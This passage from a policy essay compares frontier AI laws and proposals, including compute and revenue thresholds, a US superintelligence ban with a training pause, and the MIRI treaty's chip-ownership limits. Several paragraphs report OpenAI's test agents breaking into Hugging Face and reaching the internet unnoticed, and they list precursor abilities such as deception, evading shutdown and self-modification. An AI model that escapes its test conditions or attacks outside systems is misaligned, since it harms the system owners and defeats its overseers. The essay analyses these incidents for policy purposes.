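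| RAISE Act, as passed in 2025 | More than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million for a model; over $100 million in total | No duties | No duties | All duties |
| RAISE Act, as amended | Same figures as SB 53 | No duties | No duties | All duties |
| FRONTIER Act, basic level | More than 10²⁶ operations | No duties | No duties | Reports |
| FRONTIER Act, large | Also over $50 million revenue and at least $1 billion spending in 36 months | No duties | No duties | Risk plan, audit, registration |
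| FRONTIER Act, very large | Also over $5 billion revenue and at least $10 billion spending in 36 months | No duties | No duties | Licensed outside assessor |

The compute threshold alone exempts the hobbyist and the start-up from all of these laws. The start-up would need ten times its $20 million budget to reach 10²⁶ operations. But if training methods keep improving threefold a year, in about two years the same budget would train a model as capable as one trained with 10²⁶ operations today, and the start-up would still be exempt.

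A hypothetical fourth developer, with investors but hardly any customers, shows the effect of the revenue tests. Over three years it has spent $1.5 billion on AI development and earned $20 million, and it now spends $400 million on a training run of 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Under SB 1047 it would have had the same duties as the leading laboratory. Under SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act it is exempt from the risk plan requirement. Under the FRONTIER Act it stays at the basic level because its revenue is below $50 million. If it never releases a model, it doesn't have to publish a report, and its only remaining duty is to report incidents.

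The AI Kill Switch Act, which two congressmen introduced in July 2026, shows the problem with revenue thresholds more clearly. It would require companies to be able to shut down systems that cost over $100 million to train, but only if the operator earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). A new system has no earnings from the previous year. The sponsors introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face, but the agent responsible used a model OpenAI had not released, so the bill would probably not have covered it.

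### Competition, research and enforcement

The usual case for exempting small developers is that safety rules have fixed costs. Suppose a risk plan, an audit and the staff to run them cost $5 million a year. That is a quarter of the budget of a start-up that spends $20 million a year, but only about 0.15% of the budget of a company that spends $10 billion over three years. The same rule would hardly affect the larger company and might close the smaller one, which is why critics say that costly duties protect incumbents.

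Sponsors of these bills answer that the heavy duties apply only to companies that can easily afford them. *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, a page by that bill's supporters, said the vast majority of AI start-ups would have little or no new duty. Obernolte similarly says the FRONTIER Act "focuses oversight on the largest developers and most advanced models", in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*. This fully answers the objection in the case of the start-up in the table.

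Trade groups also worry about the cost of following different rules in different states. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), argued on 1 December 2026 that inconsistent rules burden smaller businesses most (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). That may well be true of state laws on age checks or chatbots, but it is a poor argument against the frontier laws, which apply only to businesses with a training run that costs about $200 million.

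The exemptions also protect research, since none of the tests above would affect a university with a few hundred H100s. SB 53 also provides for a plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers, if the state funds it. Such a subsidy helps small developers more than an exemption from duties that were unlikely to apply to them.

Regulating only a few companies makes enforcement possible, because a new American agency could not read safety plans from thousands of firms. Officials can identify the few developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations by their data centres and cloud contracts, and can learn enough about each one to notice a misleading report.

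### Why spare a dangerous developer for being poor?

None of these arguments shows that a small company's model is safer. A model that could help somebody make a biological weapon is equally dangerous to outsiders whether its developer earned $5 million last year or $5 billion. On Shavell's analysis, poor developers need rules more than rich ones do, because they have less to fear from a lawsuit. An exempt company can also save money by testing less, which puts pressure on rivals that must test. Anthropic praised SB 53 for creating a level playing field, according to California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection records, but the law does this only among companies above $500 million in revenue.

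Industry groups made the same objection to SB 53. In a letter the committee reproduces, CCIA and two other groups said the bill "should focus on model risk, not developer size". They cited the governor's working group, which had cautioned against tests based on a developer's general characteristics. The working group thought such tests could leave out small companies with influential models and cover large companies in other industries that were only trying out AI. The trade groups had an interest in the matter because their members include some of the largest technology companies, which would gain if challengers had to bear the same costs.

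Both the letter and the working group gave DeepSeek as their example, but it doesn't fit the complaint about SB 53 very well. DeepSeek-R1 was so far below 10²⁶ FLOP that it would have been exempt even if the law had ignored revenue. To cover it, California would need a much lower compute threshold or a test of what models can do. The worry about companies in other industries is also weaker, because a bank or a carmaker would first have to train a model using more than 10²⁶ FLOP.

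The fourth developer is the better example. It spends $400 million on a training run and avoids the main duties because it has few customers. Fixed costs don't justify exempting it, since a $5 million safety programme would add just over 1% to the cost of that run. SB 1047's test handled this better than the later tests, because anyone who can pay $100 million for compute can also pay for safety tests. Revenue measures how well a company's products sell and is a poor guide to the danger of its next model.

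The FRONTIER Act's top level uses revenue to decide who must pay for repeated outside assessments, which is a more defensible use of it. The bill is also right to ignore a company's wealth for emergency orders and incident reports. A model that is about to cause a catastrophe must be stopped whoever owns it, and reporting costs little until something goes wrong. The bill's main weakness is its middle level, where a company needs $50 million in revenue before it must write down how it would prevent a catastrophe. Removing that condition but keeping the $1 billion spending condition would cover the fourth developer without affecting any company that most people would call small.

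Small developers have more at stake when a law requires them to get permission. In October 2026 Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat from Washington State, proposed requiring every AI company to have a public charter. Companies worth $1 billion or more would need Congress's approval, and smaller ones would apply to a new federal authority, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). Her framework does not define "AI company", so even the start-up with $20 million might have to wait for a charter before it could operate.

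## A licence to train: the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

A month before Jayapal proposed her charters, Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced a bill that would require federal permission to train a large model. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493 in the Senate, H.R. 10538 in the House) would permanently outlaw superintelligence, roughly AI that outperforms people at most things. It would also stop work on models trained with at least 10²⁵ operations until a new federal department had written safety rules. The start-up with $20 million of rented chips, which all the frontier laws exempt, would just reach that threshold.

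### The two bans

The bill would forbid anyone to develop, deploy, acquire or distribute superintelligence, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. The Hong Kong news site HK01's *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年* also lists possessing and funding it.

The sponsors narrowed their definition of superintelligence within three weeks. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary Sanders and Casar released on 3 September, included systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that somebody could easily modify to do so. OpenAI released its Astra model the same day, and its president, Greg Brockman, said the model might be powerful enough to count as artificial general intelligence, as Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported. The early wording might therefore have banned a product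 already on sale. Under the definition as introduced, a system must exceed human performance across most domains, or be capable of destroying or disempowering humanity, including by overthrowing the federal government, according to *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, the Orlando Advocate's reprint of the sponsors' later press release.

Even the narrower definition is hard to apply before training, because a developer can't yet measure what the model does. The bill therefore also bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions. HK01 also mentions evading shutdown commands, unauthorised cyberattacks and recursive self-improvement, in which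 an AI builds better versions of itself.

This second ban would probably affect developers sooner than the first. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, so at least one developer already has models that can carry out unauthorised cyberattacks. Deception is an even broader category, since almost any chatbot can lie if a user asks it to play a liar. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI, so he presumably intends a narrower ban, and the department's duties include supervising the removal of dangerous abilities. But much would depend on how officials decided whether a model had a dangerous ability.

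### The pause and the permission that follows

The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, gives the most detailed account of the pause in the House bill. It reports that nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a model above the threshold, or deploy one that had not yet been released, until the new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had issued the required rules. The pause would therefore have no fixed length. Congress created the Department of Homeland Security in November 2002 and most of its parts were in place by the following March, but Congress had assembled it from 22 existing agencies. A department of AI would have to hire scarce specialists, many of them from the companies subject to the pause.

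The threshold of 10²⁵ operations is the same as the one above which the EU presumes systemic risk. It would cover far more developers than California's 10²⁶, although a company could still repeat the training of DeepSeek-R1 during the pause. The head of the department would adjust the threshold every year. If officials lowered it to keep up with better training methods, university laboratories would eventually need permission too. Under the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, officials could only raise the threshold.

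Once the rules were in place, developers would have to submit a plan before starting work and get final approval before public release. The department could inspect powerful models and order a developer to disconnect one from the internet, modify it or disable it. A company that broke the law could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* explains as forced dissolution and loss of its charter. The company could also forfeit assets and intellectual property. Individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years.

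The sponsors and the press describe no limit on chips themselves. Unlike a cap on ownership, the Act would let anyone keep buying or renting 1,000 H100s, but not use them for a run of 10²⁵ operations. Sanders proposed limits on hardware in a separate bill in March 2026. That bill would halt the construction and upgrading of large AI data centres until Congress passed safety, labour and environmental laws, and would restrict exports of AI hardware to countries without similar laws, according to Congress.wiki's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026).

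A British bill combines the two approaches. The campaign group ControlAI drafted the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, and Alex Sobel, a member of Parliament, introduced it in September 2026. According to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026), the bill would ban superintelligence and also monitor and restrict "precursors", meaning the resources and inputs used to build it. These would probably include chips.

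### Fine-tuning a large model at home

Suppose that during the pause someone at home wants to adapt the largest version of Llama 3.1 to answer questions about old tractors. Meta trained the original model with 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP and published its weights in 2024. Even after heavy compression, the weights take up about 200 gigabytes, too much for two gaming cards, so the person rents an eight-chip server online for ten hours.

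Cost: 80 H100-hours × $2.82 ≈ $226

Compute: 80 × 3,600 seconds × 989 × 10¹² × 0.40 ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁰ FLOP

The new training is about three-millionths the size of the original. A change that small does not count under the European guidelines, nor would it have under SB 1047.

Under the American bill, the size of the change does not seem to matter. Llama 3.1 took more than 10²⁵ operations to train, so the pause would cover it, and fine-tuning a covered model would be illegal. The prohibition on fine-tuning would do almost nothing if only the new training counted, as a defence lawyer could argue, because hardly anybody uses 10²⁵ operations to fine-tune a model. The person could still run the original Llama, because the pause on deployment covers only unreleased systems.

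Prosecutors would have to prove each part of the offence beyond reasonable doubt. They could take the model's training compute from Meta's publications, but many developers don't disclose theirs, and an estimate might not satisfy a jury. They would also have to show that the defendant changed the model. The cloud company's bill would prove that the defendant rented chips, but it would be weak evidence of what the chips computed. If the person owned the server and kept the result private, the government would probably never find out.

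The bill also requires recklessness, which in American criminal law usually means knowing about a substantial and unjustifiable risk and ignoring it. It is unclear which risk the person must ignore. If the risk of breaking the pause is enough, a person who knew about the law and the model's size would be guilty, however harmless the tractor model. If prosecutors had to prove disregard for other people's safety, they would almost certainly lose. The Standard describes the offence as recklessly breaching certain provisions, which fits the first reading better.

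Tom's Guide reports that the prison terms apply to certain company decision-makers and to "unaffiliated individuals", while HK01 says employees who don't make the decisions face a 10-year ban from the industry. The hobbyist could therefore go to prison for fine-tuning the model, while a Meta engineer who did the same on a manager's orders could face only the ban. This has some logic, since the hobbyist has no manager to hold responsible. A judge would be unlikely to impose anything near the maximum sentence for a tractor model, but the risk would still deter most hobbyists.

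If the person wants to strip out the model's safety training, as Lermen and colleagues did to Llama 2 for less than $200, the ban on precursor characteristics might also apply. Prosecutors would then need expert tests to show that the modified model could help someone design a weapon. The argument from harm to others supports restricting this kind of home project, but compute is a poor way to find it. The same hobbyist could fine-tune DeepSeek-R1 without breaking the pause because R1's training stayed below the threshold, even though R1 reasons better than Llama 3.1. An exemption for small modifications, with the precursor ban still in force, would remove most of the unfairness with little loss of safety.

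### What a licence adds to a report or an audit

A developer who has to file a report can start training even if no one reads it. An auditor checks whether the developer followed the rules, usually afterwards. If a licence is required, the developer may not start until the government agrees, so an official can block training by doing nothing. The FRONTIER Act uses licences only for the outside organisations that assess developers.

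In 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed something in between, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. The text published by the U.S. Congress covers systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers would have to take part in a federal testing programme before deploying such a system, or face fines of at least $1 million a day. The programme would also draw up options for preventing superintelligence, including nationalisation, according to Congress.wiki.

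| Duty | What the developer must do | If officials do nothing | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report | Give officials information | Training goes ahead | Biden's 2023 order |
| Audit | Let an outsider check its conduct | Training goes ahead | FRONTIER Act, large developers |
| Compulsory testing | Take part in government tests | Training goes ahead, but release depends on taking part | Risk Evaluation Act |
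| Licence | Persuade officials beforehand | Training does not start | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act |

The idea of licensing developers became prominent in 2023. In May, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a Senate committee that a new agency should license AI work above a certain scale and be able to revoke licences. In July, Markus Anderljung and colleagues discussed licences for deploying frontier models, and possibly for developing them, in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023). They thought licensing was justified only for the riskiest activities, where other rules looked inadequate, and might be excessive for existing models. Hawley and Blumenthal proposed a licensing body in September, two years before they settled for compulsory testing. Altman later changed his mind, and told senators in May 2025 that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous.

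### Nuclear materials as a model

Sanders and Casar compare their penalties with those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. US nuclear law is also a working example of a licence system that puts the burden of proof on the applicant, who is refused if the evidence is evenly balanced. Anyone in the United States who wants to hold enriched uranium or plutonium generally needs a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission or from a state that has taken over part of its role. The applicant must state how much material it wants and what it will use it for, and show that its staff are qualified and that its equipment and procedures will protect the public.

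In a criminal case, the burden of proof shifts to the government. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, prosecutors must show that a person wilfully held nuclear material without a licence, and the usual maximum sentence is 10 years. Building a nuclear weapon carries at least 25 years. The AI bill's 20 years for recklessness is therefore harsher than the penalty for the ordinary nuclear licensing offence, and recklessness is easier to prove than wilfulness.

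Nuclear law is lenient about small quantities. Firms and research institutions can hold up to 1.5 kilograms of natural uranium in powder and similar forms without applying for a licence. Many household smoke detectors contain a speck of radioactive americium, and the manufacturer needs a licence but the householder doesn't. A similar exemption could cover the tractor enthusiast and leave the duties with Meta. The analogy is imperfect because anyone with a fine-tuned model can make a million copies of it, which isn't possible with a smoke detector.

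A bigger difference is that no AI developer can yet demonstrate that a model it hasn't trained will be safe. A laboratory can demonstrate that its uranium storeroom is safe, because engineers can calculate how much uranium, in what arrangement, would start a chain reaction. If the new department insisted on a comparable demonstration for AI, it would refuse every applicant and the pause would never really end. If it accepted test results from smaller models and a promise to be careful, the licence might add little to an audit. The bill lets the department set this standard, so members of Congress would be voting on a licence without knowing how hard it would be to get.

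Licensing could also take too long. The operator of the Vogtle power plant in Georgia applied in March 2008 for permission to build and run two reactors, and received it in February 2012. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, it would fall 81-fold over four years. By the time a licence that took as long was granted, others could train an equally capable model with less compute than the original threshold.

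### Regulating development or use

The sponsors base their case on what AI companies have said and recently done. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, quotes past commitments by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop or pause if their models became too capable for their safeguards, and argues that none has taken meaningful steps to honour them. It also says OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice that its agents had got onto the internet in July. Several employees of leading laboratories back the bill. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, argued in a statement reported by Boston 25 News that superintelligence might turn out very well or very badly, and that nobody should take that risk. Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking for himself, said an existential catastrophe was the most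 likely outcome of the current path.

Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher who co-founded the teaching organisation fast.ai, made the best-known case against licensing in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), largely a response to the proposals of Anderljung and colleagues. He compares a model to a computer or a pen, whose maker can't guarantee that nobody will misuse it. A rule that demands such a guarantee therefore leaves powerful models in the hands of a few companies and governments. He argues that if AI becomes as powerful as the supporters of licensing fear, that concentration of power could itself destroy a free society. He would regulate how people use models, for example in medicine or hiring, and leave development open.

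Howard's argument works well for the tractor model, which affects only people with tractors, and only once someone uses it. It works less well for the break-in at Hugging Face, which happened while OpenAI was still testing the models and involved no misuse by a customer. He could reply that running an agent in a test is also a use, and that a law could require secure test conditions without licensing the training. Such a law would be much less restrictive and would cover the incidents so far. It would fail if a future model could defeat the test conditions, or if a thief or the developer released dangerous weights, since nobody could recall them. The case for licensing development therefore depends on believing that such models are close and that officials could recognise the plans for one.

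The worry about concentrated power applies to some parts of the bill more than others. A ban on superintelligence would bind the largest companies most, and they could not keep a private version. But the pause would let OpenAI and Google keep selling the models they had already released while a new competitor could not train its first. The licences that followed would favour companies with large legal departments. Howard is right about that part, and a published standard for approval would reduce the problem but not eliminate it.

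The Trump administration objects to licensing on different grounds. Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed in June 2026, rejects what it calls overly burdensome regulation and rules out mandatory licensing of new models before release. It relies instead on developers voluntarily sharing models with the government before releasing them, as ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* explains. Trump told the United Nations in September that America would encourage superintelligence, "not rein it in", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. He sees the United States as being in a winner-takes-all race with China.

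Casar acknowledged to Roll Call that some people in the industry also oppose a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. Sanders answers that Ronald Reagan negotiated a nuclear treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev. The bill would direct the government to seek a worldwide ban, but the American pause would begin without waiting for one. Chinese companies own so little of the world's AI compute that the United States could probably risk a short pause. A pause that lasts until a department is fully staffed is much harder to defend.

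### Prospects

Both bills are still in committee. They will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027 unless it passes them, which is very unlikely. The Democrats' victory in the November elections has improved the chances of a new version. The day after the vote, Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat and one of the bill's original backers in the House, called for the pause and the ban to top the party's agenda "on day 1".

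Executive Order 14409 wouldn't block the bill, because an executive order binds federal agencies and Congress can override it by statute. A presidential veto would block it unless two-thirds of both chambers voted to override, and the bill's support so far comes mainly from the left of one party. Even some AI safety campaigners are withholding support. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, credited the sponsors with taking superintelligence seriously but told Roll Call that "a more measured approach is necessary". Narrower parts of the bill, such as the power to order a dangerous system offline, look easier to pass than the pause, since the FRONTIER Act, which has a Republican sponsor, already contains a similar provision.

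## A limit of 16 chips for private owners: the MIRI draft treaty

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) would limit chip ownership as well as training, whereas the bill by Sanders and Casar would let private owners keep as many chips as they like. MIRI, a research group in Berkeley, California, wants governments to halt work on superintelligence until it can go ahead safely. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) keeps the limits of the original November 2025 draft and calls catastrophe the most likely result if anyone builds superintelligence with present methods.

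The United States and China would lead a coalition of countries, and each could veto its decisions. A new technical body would track chips, monitor data centres and adjust the limits. The MIRI paper concedes that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist.

### The limits on training

The last column gives rents and chip prices from October 2026.

| Activity | Rule in the draft | Rent or price |
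|---|---|---|
| Training with up to 10²² FLOP | Free | Up to $20,000 |
| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Report and approval | $20,000 to $2 million |
| Training with more than 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban | Over $2 million |
| Adding more than 10²³ FLOP of training to an existing model | Ban | Over $200,000 |
| Keeping up to 16 H100-equivalents | Allowed anywhere | Up to $432,000–640,000 |
| Keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents | Only in a monitored facility | Above that |

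Before a run in the middle band, the developer would have to show officials all the code and data, and the code could use only methods from an approved list. An American and a Chinese inspector, both on site, would each have to approve the run in writing, so a university in Ohio might need a Chinese official's signature for a $20,000 project. The technical body could make exceptions for work such as medical technology, self-driving vehicles and safety tests, even above 10²⁴ FLOP.

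The hobbyist who adapts Llama 3.1 to answer questions about tractors would be better off under this treaty than under the American bill. The job takes about 10²⁰ FLOP, a hundredth of the amount that needs approval. But a start-up that spent $2 million on extra training for the same model would use ten times the computation the treaty allows for training an existing model. That limit would probably also have stopped DeepSeek from turning V3 into R1, a step that took about 2 × 10²³ FLOP.

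### How the chip limit supports the training limit

Officials can't see what people compute on their own premises. The draft therefore limits people to so few unmonitored chips that reaching the banned amount of computation would take years. At 40% of peak speed, 16 H100s would take five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher and colleagues assume faster computation and get two years, which they still consider impractical for someone trying to break the rules.

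The chip limit does much less to enforce the other two thresholds. Sixteen H100s can reach 10²² FLOP in 18 days, or in a week on the paper's assumptions, so an owner could easily skip the approval without anyone noticing. The paper accepts this gap because models of that size have so far appeared harmless. The same chips can add 10²³ FLOP to an existing model in six months, or in about ten weeks on the paper's assumptions. This gap is more serious because many powerful models are already public.

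The draft limits memory as well as speed because developers can spread training over scattered hardware. The memory limit is 1,280 gigabytes, 16 times the H100's 80. For the same reason, the draft forbids owners to split up a cluster to escape the rules. Chips count as one set if they are in the same place, if the links between machines carry more than 25 gigabits a second, or if they work on a task together.

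### Who would cross the limit

A set of chips crosses the speed limit when its total TPP exceeds 16 × 15,824 = 253,184. The table shows how many of each product it takes to cross either limit, based on the makers' specifications. The last five rows use launch prices, and none of the prices include anything else the owner needs to run the hardware.

| Hardware | Number that crosses | Limit crossed | Price |
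|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 17 | Speed and memory | $459,000–680,000 |
| Nvidia B200 | 8 | Speed and memory | $240,000–400,000 |
| RTX Pro 6000 workstation card, 96 GB | 14 | Memory | $119,000 |
| RTX 4090 gaming card, 24 GB | 48 | Speed | $77,000 |
| RTX 5090 gaming card, 32 GB | 38 | Speed | $76,000 |
| Nvidia DGX Spark desktop computer, 128 GB | 11 | Memory | $44,000 |
| Apple Mac Studio, 512 GB | 3 | Memory | $28,500 |

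The limit is stricter than "16 chips" suggests, because one standard server with eight B200s exceeds it. Scher and colleagues describe the limit as about $500,000 worth of hardware, which individuals rarely own, but 38 gaming cards have the same rated speed and cost much less.

Whether those cards count depends on the definition of an AI chip. The draft includes hardware that people can effectively repurpose for AI, but leaves the details to an unwritten annex. If gaming cards count, an internet café or a visual effects studio with 48 fast PCs in one building would have to register them. If they don't, builders have an obvious way round the limit. *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, finds that some gaming cards can do some of the work of data-centre chips.

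The memory limit has odder results. It could cover three Mac Studios, which together have only a small fraction of one H100's speed and would be useless for training a large model. People buy them to run large models privately, which the treaty doesn't aim to prevent. Apple's memory serves the whole computer, so officials might decide that it isn't "accelerator memory". A rule that counted memory only in machines above a minimum speed would exempt these computers either way.

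The treaty would still let a small firm or a wealthy hobbyist run DeepSeek-R1, one of the best public models of 2025, without telling anyone. The model has 671 billion weights and takes up about 700 gigabytes, so it fits easily on 16 H100s.

### Finding the chips and moving them

The treaty text gives governments 120 days to find every set of chips above the limit and move it into a declared facility, but an appendix to the draft has a slower timetable. Officials would register clusters of more than 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10, those above 100 by day 100, and the smallest by the second year. The slower timetable is more believable. Intelligence agencies probably know where the biggest data centres are, but the authors expect that clusters of fewer than 100 chips may be quite difficult to find.

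Under MIRI's proposal, governments would find a set of 17 chips mainly through compulsory reporting, offers of money, monitoring of the black market and undercover operations in which officials pose as buyers or sellers. Sales records and whistleblowers would help somewhat. Governments would also make reasonable efforts to monitor sales of more than one H100-equivalent, in case someone builds up a cluster from single chips.

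An engineering firm with 32 H100s, worth about $1 million, would have to declare them and probably send them to a monitored data centre. It could keep using them there over the internet for permitted work. The firm couldn't avoid this by dividing them into two sets of 16. It would need approval, with 14 days' notice, to move a chip again. A broken chip would still count until officials had certified its destruction, and the firm couldn't sell the parts without permission.

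The treaty text does not guarantee the firm any money. The appendix suggests that governments might buy the chips or subsidise electricity at the monitored sites. It also mentions that the United States could use its power to take private property for public use, which requires compensation. An owner who keeps the chips but has to use them elsewhere has a weaker claim to payment than one who loses them, though Nozick would want the government to compensate the owner for any serious disadvantage. Requiring governments to offer to buy the chips would also help enforcement, because people are less likely to hide chips that they can sell at a fair price.

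Each country would set up or choose an agency to enforce the research rules and set penalties strong enough to deter violations. The draft doesn't specify prison terms, although a footnote suggests that countries might treat the deliberate pursuit of superintelligence as a crime against humanity. The draft also presumes that any unauthorised AI development that breaks the training limits is an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever the developer meant to make. This would be plainly false for a company that trained a translation model with 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

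### New chips and new ideas

The technical body would also track AI chips from the factory onwards. Factories that it couldn't monitor would have to stop making them, and the United States and China could cap the world's yearly output. Under the article on production, officials would follow every new AI chip until it was installed in a declared cluster. Read literally, that article would leave private owners with only the chips they already have. But the article on ownership is written as if people will go on buying small numbers, so the draft would need revising to make the two consistent.

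The draft restricts research as well, because better methods would soon make the chip limit useless. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, officials would have to lower the limit at the same rate to keep the same protection:

| Years after the treaty starts | H100-equivalents | RTX 4090 gaming cards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 47 |
| 1 | 5.3 | 15 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 5 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 1 |

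By the third year, a person with two gaming cards would be over the limit. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers and say trying would be morally undesirable. They would instead ban or supervise the design of faster or more efficient AI chips and research that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. Research on particular uses, such as drug discovery and medical diagnosis, would stay legal.

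The MIRI paper calls restrictions on research "controversial and normally a bad idea" but says there is no alternative. It argues that enforcement is feasible because the leading AI companies together have only about 5,000 technical staff. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, keep track of where they work and place auditors in some organisations.

They also expect negligible damage outside AI, which seems optimistic. The draft restricts advances in manufacturing AI chips, and they note that some of the same processes are used to make smartphone chips. A long freeze on those advances could affect almost every electronic product.

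Even a strict ban might fail suddenly. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed to reach a given level of performance about sevenfold, equivalent to two years of ordinary progress. One comparable idea, published abroad or leaked, would let 16 chips do what previously took more than 100.

### The argument from unequal costs

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, and Nate Soares, its president, would accept an even lower limit. On the website of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they suggest that owning more than about eight unmonitored H100s might be made illegal. They don't claim to know that nine are dangerous, but they argue that setting the limit too high would be far worse than setting it too low. They say that "everyone dies" if the limit is too high, while one that is too low hampers a few people with interesting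 projects, who would have needed at least $270,000 for nine chips.

The argument can be put as a comparison. A limit is worthwhile if

*p* × *q* × *L* > *C*,

where *p* is the probability of a catastrophe without the limit, *q* is the chance that the limit would prevent it, *L* is the loss in a catastrophe and *C* is the cost of the limit. Suppose the catastrophe kills all 8 billion people and each life is worth $1 million, a low figure by the standards of rich countries. Then *L* is $8,000 trillion, without counting future generations.

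The table uses two invented costs. In the first, 10,000 owners each lose $50,000 a year for ten years, a total of $5 billion. In the second, the limit comes with research bans that cost the world about 1% of its output for ten years, or $12 trillion.

| Chance of catastrophe | Chance the limit prevents it | Expected benefit | Net result if the cost is $5 billion | Net result if the cost is $12 trillion |
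|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | $400 trillion | +$400 trillion | +$388 trillion |
| 10% | 1% | $8 trillion | +$8 trillion | −$4 trillion |
| 0.1% | 10% | $800 billion | +$795 billion | −$11 trillion |
| 1 in a million | 10% | $800 million | −$4 billion | −$12 trillion |

If the only cost falls on chip owners, Yudkowsky and Soares have a strong case for the limit. Its expected benefit equals its cost if it has about a 1 in 1.6 million chance of saving the world, and few people could confidently put the chance lower than that. The case is much less clear if, as Scher and colleagues believe, the limit works only together with a costly ban on research.

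The probability in the first column covers only catastrophes that would start in clusters of between eight and 1,000 chips, because only those matter to the choice between the two limits. Scher and colleagues write that many experts put the chance of human extinction from AI at around 10%, but most of that danger comes from companies with hundreds of thousands of chips, which a limit of 1,000 would also cover. With today's methods, the probability for the smaller clusters is far below 10%, though it would rise if methods improved.

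Second, a limit could itself contribute to a catastrophe, such as a war over an attack on a data centre or a permanent dictatorship. If it raises the probability of an equally bad outcome by *r*, the expected benefit becomes (*pq* − *r*) × *L*. In the third row of the table, *pq* is 1 in 10,000, so an *r* of 1 in 10,000 would cancel the whole benefit. Nobody can estimate either number that precisely. The choice then depends on comparing two small and uncertain chances of disaster, rather than on weighing the frustration of a few hobbyists against the end of the world.

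The argument also has no natural stopping point. Anyone who prefers a limit of eight chips to 16 because one kind of mistake is so much worse than the other could prefer four to eight, and then one to four. A limit of one H100 would apply to anyone with three RTX 4090s. The growing burden of enforcing the limit against ordinary people has to keep it from falling further, and should be weighed from the start. Scher and colleagues do weigh it, choosing 16 partly because it affects few hobbyists and because smaller clusters are so hard to find, though they would let the technical body lower the limit to eight.

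### Aguirre's higher limits

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, also wants to prevent superintelligence but would not restrict small owners. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre 2025) proposes a worldwide cap of 10²⁷ FLOP on training, a thousand times the MIRI figure and twice the compute used to train Grok 4. It would also limit the speed of any running AI system to 10²⁰ FLOP/s, equal to about 100,000 H100s.

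Aguirre's plan applies to fast-linked clusters of 10¹⁸ FLOP/s or more, but doesn't limit how many chips a person may own. Reaching that threshold takes about 1,000 H100s, which cost at least $27 million. Locks built into the chips would stop such a cluster from computing unless a remote regulator regularly renewed its permission. Aguirre thinks current chips could support a first version, although secure mechanisms are years from wide use.

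Each proposal is internally consistent. A thousand H100s would need 80 years to perform 10²⁷ FLOP but could pass MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ in a month, so a ban on training at 10²⁴ FLOP requires control of much smaller clusters. The choice between a limit of 16 chips and one of 1,000 depends on which models are too dangerous to train.

Aguirre's cap would have allowed every model in Epoch AI's records as of mid-2026, including those that have already attacked other people's computers. In *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of the same essay, Aguirre concedes that a compute cap is a blunt tool and is unlikely to stop dangerous human-level systems unless it is quite low. He would control such systems with strict liability and licences based on what a model can do. He also admits that faster hardware would bring smaller clusters under the rules, perhaps even single chips, and that better methods might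 make the cap irrelevant or force regulators to lower it.

Aguirre's plan is clearly better for private owners, since no set-up in the table of consumer and workshop hardware comes anywhere near 1,000 H100s. It is also easier to enforce. Its weakness is that a government must be confident that models trained with a thousand times MIRI's training limit won't escape control. A government without that confidence could lower the training cap and still exempt small clusters, accepting that a few owners might secretly exceed the cap.

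### Countries outside the coalition

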